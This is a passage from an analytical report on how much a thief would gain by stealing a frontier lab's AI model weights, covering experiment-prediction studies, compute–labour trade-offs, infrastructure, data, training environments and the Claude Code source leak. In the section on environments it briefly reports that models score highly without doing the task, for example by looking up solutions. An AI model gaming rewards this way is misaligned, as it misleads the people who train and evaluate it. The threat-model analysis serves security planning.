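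The main measure was rank correlation, which compares the predicted order of the experiments with the actual order. A score of 1 means the two orders match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table also includes a simple statistical method that predicts each result from the most similar past experiments. The two columns cover different test experiments, so scores are best compared within each column.

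| Basis for the prediction | Records from the same set-up | Records from other set-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Simple statistical method with records | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

General ability and private experience each contribute here, and they work best together. The simple method did reasonably well in familiar settings but badly elsewhere. Claude could use the same records in a new setting because it knew enough about AI training to judge which lessons still applied.

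Within a single set-up, having the experiment records mattered more than having the best model. Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on experiments with a 100-million-parameter language model. The weakest model with the records scored 0.64, slightly above the strongest without them, which scored 0.62. Raising Claude Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum improved its score only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding the records at low effort improved it to 0.89. A thief who wants to continue a lab's line of work could therefore find the records more useful than a better model.

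But Wang and colleagues put the records in the model's input and left its weights unchanged, so a thief who took only the weights would get none of the improvement. If a lab trained its internal research model on its records, the weights would presumably hold some of the improvement, as they did when Wen and colleagues trained a model on public results. Wang and colleagues call this kind of training a natural next step and warn that better prediction could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives of experiments.

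Rerunning all 2,653 experiments in the archive would cost only about $430,000 in chip time, at the $2.50 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn assume for an H100. A frontier lab's record would be much harder to replace if it included many experiments on large models.

### Tests built from a lab's own problems

OpenAI used to test its models with OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of questions drawn from problems that had held up its own projects. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company dropped the test because a review found some problems unsolvable under test conditions, which made low scores hard to interpret.

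Its main replacement for this purpose uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's internal research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. In a later system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41. That is below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability in AI self-improvement, a category in its safety framework.

This is good evidence that the model can do useful work inside OpenAI, but only limited evidence about research judgement, because finding out why an experiment broke is different from deciding whether it was worth running. The score also doesn't show where the skill came from. GPT-6 Astra might have learned OpenAI's habits in training, or it might be very good at searching unfamiliar code. Giving the same bugs to an equally strong model from another company would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI has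 published no such result.

To show that a private record adds much to a model's judgement, a lab would need to make several comparisons without giving any model access to the lab's files. It would have to use experiments run after the records ended and leave out any that nearly repeat earlier ones.

| Comparison | What a large difference would show |
|---|---|
| The same model before and after training on the lab's private record | The training improved the model's judgement |
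| A model trained on the private record and one trained on as many public results | The private record teaches something that published research does not |
| The privately trained model and an ordinary model that can read the recipient's own records | The recipient would gain from the theft |

The lab would then have to repeat the test on another organisation's experiments, because a model could do very well on the lab's own and still be of little use to a recipient. No lab appears to have published such a comparison. The work on trained predictors uses public results, and Wang and colleagues did no training.

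### Would the judgement work at another lab?

A sceptic can reasonably object that much apparent research judgement is familiarity with one codebase, one size of model and one kind of chip. Wang and colleagues give a clear example from Nanochat, a small open training project that already used Muon, a method for adjusting weights during training. They compared predictions of how a variant of Muon would affect Nanochat. Most similar changes recorded in other set-ups had helped, so the simple statistical method predicted that the variant would improve Nanochat by 0.018 on the team's measure. It made the model worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted that the variant would make the model worse by 0.035.

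Some skills are specific to one lab by design. One of OpenAI's tests asks models to write low-level code for the company's own hardware. A recipient with different chips would benefit from a model's general skill at writing such code, but not from what it had learned about OpenAI's hardware.

The usual reply is that models can predict outcomes even for ideas they have never seen. Besides their main test, Wen and colleagues tested their system on 33 comparisons based on unpublished ideas, which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

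A model that judges unseen ideas well may still do poorly at an unfamiliar lab. Mule and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters that scored 77% on language-processing research, compared with 61% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. On newer research from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the same model scored 46%, level with GPT-5. A version trained to reason scored 67% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, so the score doesn't always fall that far.

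The evidence from Wang and colleagues is more favourable to transfer. Records from other set-ups alone helped Claude rank experiments better in all five set-ups where the team tested this. When Claude chose three experiments out of sixteen, these records cut the average loss from missing the best one by about half, although its choices got slightly worse in Marin, an open project. In a longer trial of eight rounds, 244 records from the same set-up improved the best result by 15.8%, while the same number from other set-ups improved it by 11.6%. Nearly three-quarters of the benefit therefore came from lessons that carried over between set-ups.

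This finding supports the skill claim, but it also means that any one lab's record is less special. If lessons carry over easily, the recipient could learn many of them from its own experiments, open projects or another developer. A private record is most useful to a thief when its lessons are general enough to use elsewhere and too expensive to learn independently.

Lessons about very large training runs fit that description best, and the published tests do not cover them. All five set-ups in the transfer test used models with 100 to 190 million parameters. Jaffe and Sherburn gave each attempt a single chip. OpenAI warns that success on its small training test does not show that a model can plan and operate training runs at frontier scale.

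## How much research could a recipient do with less compute?

The recipient of a stolen model needs chips to use it, however good its judgement is. Some chips must run copies of the model, which plan experiments, write code and interpret results, and the rest must run the experiments. Most possible recipients have fewer chips than a leading lab, so the model's value to them depends partly on whether extra copies can make up for running fewer experiments.

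### Running the copies

The clearest example of what many copies of a model can do comes from mathematics, where testing an idea doesn't require training a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the problem of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model worked on it at the same time. They found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. By then they had sent 2.7 million messages and written about 130 billion tokens.

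OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the roughly 300 billion tokens used in the whole effort would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. The internal model may cost more or less to run.

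The whole effort was larger because OpenAI did not know in advance which problem its agents could solve. It started them on all the open Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics, and on several others. Nearly 100 agents then solved a problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that the related Navier–Stokes problem was the most promising target and moved agents to it. More than half of the tokens went to other problems, so a recipient who had enough compute for only one attempt would have had to guess the right problem.

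A recipient with fewer chips could do the same work more slowly. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take 100 agents about a year. It might take longer, because OpenAI also shared each group's most useful ideas with the other groups, and 100 agents would produce fewer ideas to share. In AI research, the agents would also have had to train models to test their ideas.

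### Running the experiments

Most of labs' compute spending goes to experiments, as section 1 noted. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D) and $1.8 billion on running models for users. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, attribute 9.6% of the R&D figure to the final training runs of OpenAI's released models. The rest went to experiments, model-written training text, and models that OpenAI never released. On these estimates, about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending went to R&D other than final training runs.

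The OpenAI figures are rough. They come from documents that investors saw in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection, and Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. But two much smaller Chinese companies that published their accounts before going public show a similar pattern. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute in a year and used about 22.6% of it for final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million and used about 12.3%.

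If most of the cost lies in finding out what works, a recipient who already knows can save money by skipping many of the experiments. For this reason, Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits that expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the matter. For a stolen research model, the saving depends on whether the knowledge claim is true. A model that has learned which ideas failed at large scale would spare the recipient the most expensive experiments, while one that only reasons well would have to propose them again.

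Spending on compute has grown quickly since 2024. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expected to spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, and its commitments for all compute in 2026 are about $50 billion. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute in 2025, compared with $2.7 billion on serving users. Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026 (EconoTimes, 2026), and the company plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026).

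None of these figures separates the chips that run research agents from the chips that run experiments, but they give a sense of scale. A recipient with a tenth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget would spend $5 billion a year, as much as OpenAI spent on all its R&D compute in 2024.

### How far can labour replace compute?

Economists describe how inputs combine to produce an output with a production function. A common one, applied to AI research, is

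R = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where R is the rate of progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, from people and AI together. The number ρ determines how easily labour and compute can replace each other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

When σ is close to 0, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, much as a delivery company needs drivers and vans. When σ is large, plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 1 the formula becomes R = √(K × L), so doubling labour always multiplies progress by about 1.4. But when σ is below 1, a shortage of compute caps progress, however much labour is added.

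The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates of any real organisation. Suppose the lab has experiment compute K = 1 and research labour L = 1, so its rate of progress is also 1. The recipient has K = 0.1 and L = 0.2, and the stolen model raises its labour to the lab's level (L = 1).

| Elasticity σ | Rate before the theft | Rate after, if experiments keep all the chips | Rate after, if copies take half the chips |
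|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 (1.36 times as high) | 0.10 (0.71 times as high) |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.32 (2.24 times as high) | 0.22 (1.58 times as high) |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.43 (2.97 times as high) | 0.37 (2.57 times as high) |

If σ is 0.5 and K is 0.1, adding labour cannot raise R above 0.2. The formula then has ρ = −1 and becomes R = 1/(½/K + ½/L). Adding labour shrinks the second term in the brackets towards zero but leaves the first at 5, so R can only approach 1/5.

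The last column assumes that running the copies takes half of the recipient's chips. If σ is 0.5, the recipient does less research than before the theft, because it has given up scarce experiments for labour it can't use. Its best choice under these assumptions is to use about a tenth of its chips for copies, which makes research only 8% faster than before the theft. If σ is 2, the recipient more than doubles its rate of research even with half of its chips running copies.

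The example treats the stolen model only as extra labour. The previous section's evidence suggests that a model can also choose better experiments, and so get more out of each chip. Suppose the recipient had been choosing experiments so badly that it got only half as much out of each chip as the lab did, giving it an effective K of 0.05. With σ at 0.5, and ignoring the chips needed to run the copies, the theft would then multiply its rate by 2.3, from 0.08 to 0.18. The model's better judgement makes the theft more valuable to the recipient, but it doesn't change where the recipient ends up relative to the lab, because the lab uses the same model to choose its own experiments.

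### Why estimates of σ disagree

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. If a lab responds to such a change by buying far more compute per employee, compute is probably replacing labour. Whitfill and Wu compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices, and estimated σ at 2.58. If that estimate is right, a recipient could make up for much of its shortage of chips with copies of the model.

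They then tried a different assumption, that labs need experiments close to the size of their best models because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. The relevant input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. Although computing became cheaper, frontier models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Labs nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on compute. When buyers spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive, they usually have no good substitute for it. The estimate of σ was −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

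The same records therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what counts as an experiment. They are also limited, since Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and had to estimate many of the wages. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. It doesn't matter much if a third is the wrong fraction, but if the fraction changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a fixed fraction implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

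How much research a recipient could do depends partly on what it wants to build. With a tenth of the lab's research compute, it could run as many experiments as the lab does if it worked on models that take a tenth as much compute to train. It would have too few experiments only if it tried to match the lab's largest models. The answer also depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. If a lab can learn what it needs from experiments that use a thousandth of the compute of a full-size run, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. If a stolen model were unusually good at making these predictions, that skill would help a recipient with few chips more than the model's skill at writing code would.

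*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a middle value of 1 for σ. It gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7 instead of one half, because staff account for about 70% of R&D spending in US statistics. With that weight, the recipient in the example above would reach half the lab's rate if it used all its chips for experiments.

But AI labs spend a much larger share of their money on computing than most organisations that do R&D. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $2.9 billion went to staff and everything else except compute. Even if all of that $2.9 billion had gone to research staff, labour would have made up only about 40% of Anthropic's research spending. With a labour weight of 0.4, the recipient would do research at about a quarter of the lab's rate. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*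 points out that AI might take over some work that now counts as a non-labour expense, which would push the weight back up.

The most recent of these studies, Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), uses a σ of 0.61 and considers values from 0 to 0.83. His σ describes how well progress on one research task can make up for a lack of progress on another, so these values don't support the pessimistic rows of the table. He models the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately leaves out experiment compute. He took the 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of how automation affects the economy, not from observations of AI labs.

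Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for experiment compute at a modern lab. For a recipient with a tenth of a lab's chips, plausible results range from almost no gain to a near-tripling. Labs could narrow this range, for example by giving some research teams fewer chips and others fewer agents, then comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials.

### When people still have to do part of the work

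The worked example also assumed that the stolen model could do everything the lab's researchers do. If people still have to do part of the work, more copies will help less. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. That does not mean they did eight times as much research, because researchers also have to choose problems, discuss results and decide what to do next.

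Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI has not sped up the other half. If the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the job is 1, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. If half of that code is padding or does things barely worth doing, useful code has increased only fourfold and the researcher is twice as productive. If every project instead needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double the researcher's output, because the other half of each project would take as long as before.

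The researcher's projects still need chips. With 2.8 units of labour and unchanged compute, the production function gives a rate of progress 1.5 to 1.8 times as high, for values of σ from 0.5 to 2. So an eightfold increase in code can produce less than a doubling of progress, even at a lab with plenty of chips. This is compatible with the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, in which Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

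A recipient has the further problem that it needs people to do the unautomated work. Tadepalli derives the most research an organisation could do if it had unlimited AI labour:

maximum research = H × [1/(1 − α)]^(1/(1 − σ))

Here H is the research the organisation's human staff could do alone, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is his elasticity between tasks. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.61, the maximum is 5.9 times H. If σ is close to 0, the maximum is only about twice H. Since the maximum is proportional to H, a recipient with a tenth of the lab's researchers has a tenth of the lab's maximum, even with the same model.

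This limit rises steeply as AI takes over more tasks. When α is 0.9 and σ is 0.61, the limit is more than 300 times what the staff could do, and a recipient would run out of chips to run copies on long before reaching it. Tadepalli expects chips to become the main constraint. He simulated whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of compute. In 80% of the simulations, the amount of AI labour each chip could supply was a tighter constraint than the range of tasks AI could do. A better internal research model would therefore reduce a recipient's need for skilled staff but not its need for chips.

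People who expect very fast progress also allow for such limits. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a lab runs 200,000 copies of a model that codes better than any human, and this speeds up the lab's progress on algorithms only fourfold.

### Can know-how make up for missing chips?

The stolen model might also give the recipient techniques for training better models with the chips it has. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, the MIT study introduced in section 1, attributes 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to training compute. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B, the best model at the start of the period studied, and GPT-4.5, the best at the end. Over the same period, the techniques that spread through the whole field were worth as much as a 7.5-fold increase in compute.

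Private know-how matters more for smaller models, where some developers used their compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. An advantage of that size would more than make up for having a tenth of another developer's chips, but only if the recipient would accept a less capable model.

Having a company's techniques doesn't guarantee the same results, though. After allowing for release dates and differences between companies, the most efficient tenth of models still got at least 41 times as much from their compute as the least efficient tenth. Some of this variation reflects deliberate choices, such as specialising a model in one subject. But some probably reflects luck and trial and error, which a recipient would face too.

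The study has limits as evidence about stolen models. It compares the compute used to train finished models but doesn't count the experiments that produced the training recipes, so a lab that ran thousands of experiments to find an efficient recipe appears to have used little compute. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and relies on outside estimates of the compute used for many closed models.

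One study estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later removed well-known improvements from small models to measure how much each had contributed, reporting the results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

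Most of the rest seems to come from improvements that help more as models get larger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that at the scale of 2023 models, the switch reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

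That last figure is extrapolated far beyond the largest model they trained, which had only 29 million parameters, so small errors in the measured trend would change the figure considerably. Even so, the trend supports the point in section 1 that a recipe is worth less to a recipient who cannot train at scale.

A recipient with few chips would also have trouble recognising such techniques. A change that greatly improves large models may do little for a small one, or even make it worse. The stolen model might propose an architecture as important as the transformer, and the recipient could reject it after a test too small to show its value. A recipient with many chips could run a larger test. If the model already contained the lab's finding that the technique worked at scale, a recipient with few chips would avoid this mistake, but still couldn't use the technique at the scale where it helps.

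Even a well-equipped recipient would probably get less than the reported gain from each of the lab's techniques, because they would overlap with good methods it already has. When Gundlach and colleagues measured improvements separately and multiplied the results, they got a factor of 21.7, but applying the improvements together gave a factor of only 7.9.

One study finds that private techniques matter most for small models, and the other finds that better algorithms favour large ones, but the two measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues mainly tested changes in a model's design and training method up to 2023, and ran no experiments on training data. In the other study, the differences between companies also include better data and the use of large models to teach small ones. The know-how that would most help a recipient with few chips may therefore concern data, which the next section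 covers.

### Which recipients would gain most?

Unless a recipient has very few chips, its existing chips and staff affect the result more than uncertainty about σ does. The table below applies the production function to three invented recipients. As before, the lab has K = 1, L = 1 and a rate of 1. For the two larger recipients, the theft raises labour to 1, and the copies use chips at the same rate as in the earlier example. The small group runs as many copies as is worthwhile. The ranges cover values of σ from 0.5 to 2.

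| Recipient | Compute before the theft | Labour before the theft | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.62–0.64 | 0.87–0.88 |
| State with large clusters | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29–0.33 | 0.62–0.70 |
| Small group | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | at most 0.005 |

The rival lab's research rate ends up closest to that of the lab it stole from, but it rises only about 1.4-fold because the rival started with plenty of research labour. In practice it would gain even less, because it would already have its own internal research model. If the two models were about equally good, the rival might gain more from the other lab's techniques than from the stolen model's labour, and it has the clusters to test those techniques at full scale.

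Among the larger recipients, the state gains the most, and its rate more than doubles at any value of σ. It has chips that its researchers can't use well, and the model supplies the research skill it lacks. Such recipients could exist, since Epoch AI finds that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. A government could direct some of the compute in its territory to research, although chips spread over many owners and locations are harder to use than one large cluster. The table assumes that the model can do all of the research. If people still had to do half of it, a state with few experienced researchers would gain much less.

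*AI 2027* is more optimistic than the capacity-limited cases above. It assumes China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing a model that makes its developer 50% faster.

The small group's research rate stays below 1% of the lab's. Even if it ran no experiments and used every chip to run copies of the model, it could run less than 2% of the AI workforce in the example. Renting more chips would help, but a group that could rent enough to make a significant difference would no longer count as small here.

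A recipient with less compute could still do valuable work that needs few experiments. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours. If they wrote tokens at the same rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, they would have written about 700 million, which would cost less than $40,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. A group with a stolen model of that quality could afford many attempts of this size at problems in mathematics or software. But to use the model to develop better AI systems at anything like the lab's pace, the group would have to find a partner with chips or sell the weights to one.

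## What do infrastructure, data and organisation add?

The amount of work an organisation gets from each chip depends on software, though the worked examples in the previous section treated it as the same for every organisation. A lab also relies on data, tests, users and working routines that its weights don't contain. People who doubt that a stolen model carries a lab's research capacity are mostly thinking of these things.

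### Getting the work out of the chips

Some of the software is specific to one kind of chip. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to the others. *Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee et al., 2026) notes that FlashAttention, a widely used attention kernel, has needed a new version for each generation of Nvidia chips. Each version has typically run 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the one before, and writing such kernels still takes expert teams months. An organisation without the latest kernel can train the same model, but it needs more chip time.

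Other software keeps training going when hardware fails. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) work in step, so one failure stops them all. Meta's Llama 3 run had a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. Ordinary recovery takes up to 10 of those minutes, which leaves 8 for training, or 44% of the time. Meta's new software divides the cluster into groups that each hold a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops. This raises productive time to 80%, so the same chips do 1.8 times as much training.

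A chip can return wrong numbers and keep running without an error message, which engineers call silent data corruption. In a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, such faults caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced the faults to seven machines, and some investigations took days. In one case, 32 of the model's two trillion parameters had suddenly become enormous.

Good software can keep these losses small. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that removes a whole group of suspect machines without waiting to find the exact fault. It kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive up to 97% of the time. By contrast, *MeCeFO* (2025) cites an Alibaba report that handling failures took up 31% of the time.

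How much a recipient would need this recovery software depends on the size of its cluster. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. At that rate, a group with 1,000 GPUs, eight to a server, would be interrupted about twice a week and could restart by hand. A rival lab has its own recovery software. The software would matter most to a state that has gathered large clusters but never run a job across them, though such a state could start from the designs that Meta and ByteDance have published.

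### Ten people to retrain GPT-4

OpenAI's talk about pretraining GPT-4.5 suggests how much know-how a codebase can hold. According to the notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model took hundreds of people and almost all of the company's effort, though Business Insider reported the remark as being about GPT-4. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, thought retraining GPT-4 would now take only five to ten people, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. OpenAI had already used much of the work from the GPT-4.5 programme to train GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's calibre, and Paino said that run needed far fewer people.

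If ten people can now repeat work that once took hundreds, much of what the original team worked out must be in the code, settings and monitoring tools that the ten people would use. A thief could copy all of those. On this evidence, a lab's codebase may hold more of its ability to build models than the weights of any one model do.

The figures come from remarks in a conversation, though, and the ten would be OpenAI's own staff, who know the code and work on clusters that colleagues keep running. Paino was also talking only about the training run, not the research that produced the recipe. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, explained part of the drop differently. He said that a thing is much easier to do once you know somebody has done it. Anyone can learn from a press release that it has been done.

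OpenAI could not have trained GPT-4.5 on the same software as GPT-4, because no single cluster had enough chips and the run had to use several. Work on GPT-4.5 began about a year before training, and the research and systems teams spent six to nine months designing the model and its infrastructure together. A recipient with the codebase could probably retrain the lab's last model with a small team, but would have to do much of this design work itself to build a bigger one.

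### Data and training environments

A data pipeline collects, cleans and mixes the text that a model learns from. ByteDance changes the mixture during a training run, starting with general text and later adding more science, code and mathematics. Engineers stop jobs to make such changes, and over three months ByteDance recorded 9,582 deliberate restarts to alter code or data, 17% of all the interruptions it logged. A copied pipeline therefore contains the latest settings, but it includes the reasons for them only if somebody wrote them down.

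Labs also make or buy environments for reinforcement learning. Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at frontier labs, younger AI companies and start-ups that build environments. A copy of a simple website costs about $20,000, and one interviewee put a convincing copy of a product like Slack at around $300,000. Individual tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. If it all went on tasks at those prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million of them.

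Without good environments, a lab wastes the compute it spends on reinforcement learning. Models find ways to score highly without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution in a later version of the same code. The people who build environments need many rounds of checking to close such loopholes, and one founder called maintaining quality at scale the industry's main bottleneck.

Environments are easy to copy, since many come as self-contained software packages that run on any suitable machine. Labs pay four to five times as much for exclusive rights to an environment, so they evidently think copies would help their rivals. But Barber and Denain cite an estimate that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. Someone who stole the tasks would save the $200 to $2,000 it cost to make each one, but would still have to pay for the compute to train on them,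 which is the larger expense.

A recipient can also buy data legally. Forbes found that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). The purchases include some reinforcement learning environments, though nobody has estimated how many.

Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, expects private datasets to lose much of their value. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he argues that most of them record work, such as surveys and worked case studies, that AI can now redo. This is plausible for case studies but less so for training environments. A researcher at one lab complained to Barber and Denain that most people have AI throw together a buggy copy of a website, which is useless for training.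 A stolen model could write thousands of environments in a week, but the recipient would still have to find out which of them reward cheating.

### Private tests and users

A lab's private tests, such as the held-out codebase described in section 2, keep it from mistaking memorisation for progress. A thief could copy them but has little need to, because almost any organisation has unpublished code or documents it could use instead. The lab's record of how each earlier model scored would be more useful, since it would show the thief whether a new run was progressing as expected.

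Users provide data that is harder to replace. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and automatically checked the results for unsafe behaviour. This gave a preview of how the model would behave with real users, which invented test questions can't fully provide. Companies also turn records of use into training tasks, as Barber and Denain describe with the example of Cursor, which makes a coding tool.

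A thief could copy stored conversations, but they would slowly go out of date as people used AI for different things. McGrew treats such data as the exception to his argument, because it depends on customers trusting the company with it. To collect new conversations, a recipient would need its own users, which a rival lab already has but a secret government programme might never attract. Lacking new conversations matters less for AI research than for consumer products, because a lab's own researchers are the main users of an internal research model.

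### The harness and the Claude Code leak

The harness can change how well a model does on a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the harness for one of OpenAI's prominent test scores. A recipient who ran stolen weights in a poor harness might underestimate the model's capabilities.

In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the code of Claude Code, a leading harness. Anthropic's models use this program to read files, run commands and write software on a user's computer. Companies usually scramble such code before distributing it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026), the security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed on March 31 that version 2.1.88 included an internal debugging file that let anyone unscramble the code. The file revealed about 512,000 lines. Anthropic told TechSpot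 (2026) that the cause was human error and that no sensitive customer data or credentials were exposed. The leak did not include the models' weights.

Anthropic withdrew the package quickly, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies of the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*. They also found features that Anthropic had not released. VentureBeat thought competitors would learn most from the way Claude Code manages its memory, which keeps an agent from getting confused during long sessions.

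It is unknown whether any competitor gained from the leak. Nobody appears to have published a measurement, such as the same model's results before and after a rival adopted the leaked memory design. A company that borrowed the design would have little reason to say so, and any gain would be hard to isolate because rivals were also improving their own harnesses and models.

The leak does show how completely a harness can become public. Someone who later stole Anthropic's weights would already have a harness designed for its models, although perhaps an old one. That harness would lack whatever connects Anthropic's research agents to the company's clusters and experiment records, so the thief would have to write an equivalent for their own systems.

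### How teams decide what to trust

Large training runs also depend on a team's habits. During the GPT-4.5 run, a crash recurred about once every hundred or thousand steps. The team could easily have ignored it, but made a point of not tolerating such errors. Staff voted on the likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. The cause was a bug in how PyTorch, a public software library, adds up numbers, in a part of the code that most users never reach. Fixing it also resolved several problems that had seemed unrelated.

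The team also had to judge which warning signs to leave alone. One member said that about half of the worrying signs during the run turned out to be harmless. Stopping for every one would have wasted time on the cluster, but ignoring them all could have ruined the model. Before the run, OpenAI had tested proposed changes in a series of large trials to check that improvements found on small models persisted in larger ones. It dropped some of those ideas, and the finished code contains only the ones it kept.

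A thief could copy launch checklists, test results and the written reasons for dropping an idea, but not the staff's experience of which alarms had mattered before. Some of this experience might be put into words. Oliaro and colleagues studied how people guide AI agents that write kernels, and collected the most useful questions people asked into a bank that an agent can use to question itself. With additions from public sources, the bank has 101 core questions. It is an early attempt to write down this kind of experience, and the questions have been tried in practice in only 29 cases, too few for the bank to count as a replacement.

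### Absent from the weights, but still copyable

The resources view is right that weights alone leave out much of a lab's research capacity. But it is a much weaker argument about theft, because most of what is missing is also stored as files, which a thief could copy too.

| Part of a lab | Could a thief copy it? | Could a model help rebuild it? | What the recipient would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
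| Kernels and training code | Yes | Yes, especially kernels | Versions that suit its own chips |
| Failure-recovery software | Yes | Probably, from published designs | A large cluster to test it on |
| Data and environments | Yes | Partly, with a lot of checking | Chips to train on them |
| Private tests | Yes | Yes, from its own unpublished text | Scores of earlier models |
| Harness | Yes | Yes | Connections to its own systems |
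| User feedback | Only what the lab has stored | No | Users |
| Working routines | Only what staff wrote down | Partly | Experienced people |

However, the stolen pieces might not work separately. *Orchard* (2026), which describes open software for training agents, points out that datasets, training recipes and tests are often tied to one harness or one set of infrastructure. A thief who has a lab's environments but not the system that runs them might have to adapt every environment. But adapting them is ordinary engineering, which is what the stolen model does best.

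A thief would gain skilled labour from a lab's weights, and would use the lab's code to make its own chips and staff more productive. A lab that guarded its weights much more closely than its code could therefore lose more research capacity through the code than through the weights.

### Could a model rebuild what the thief left behind?

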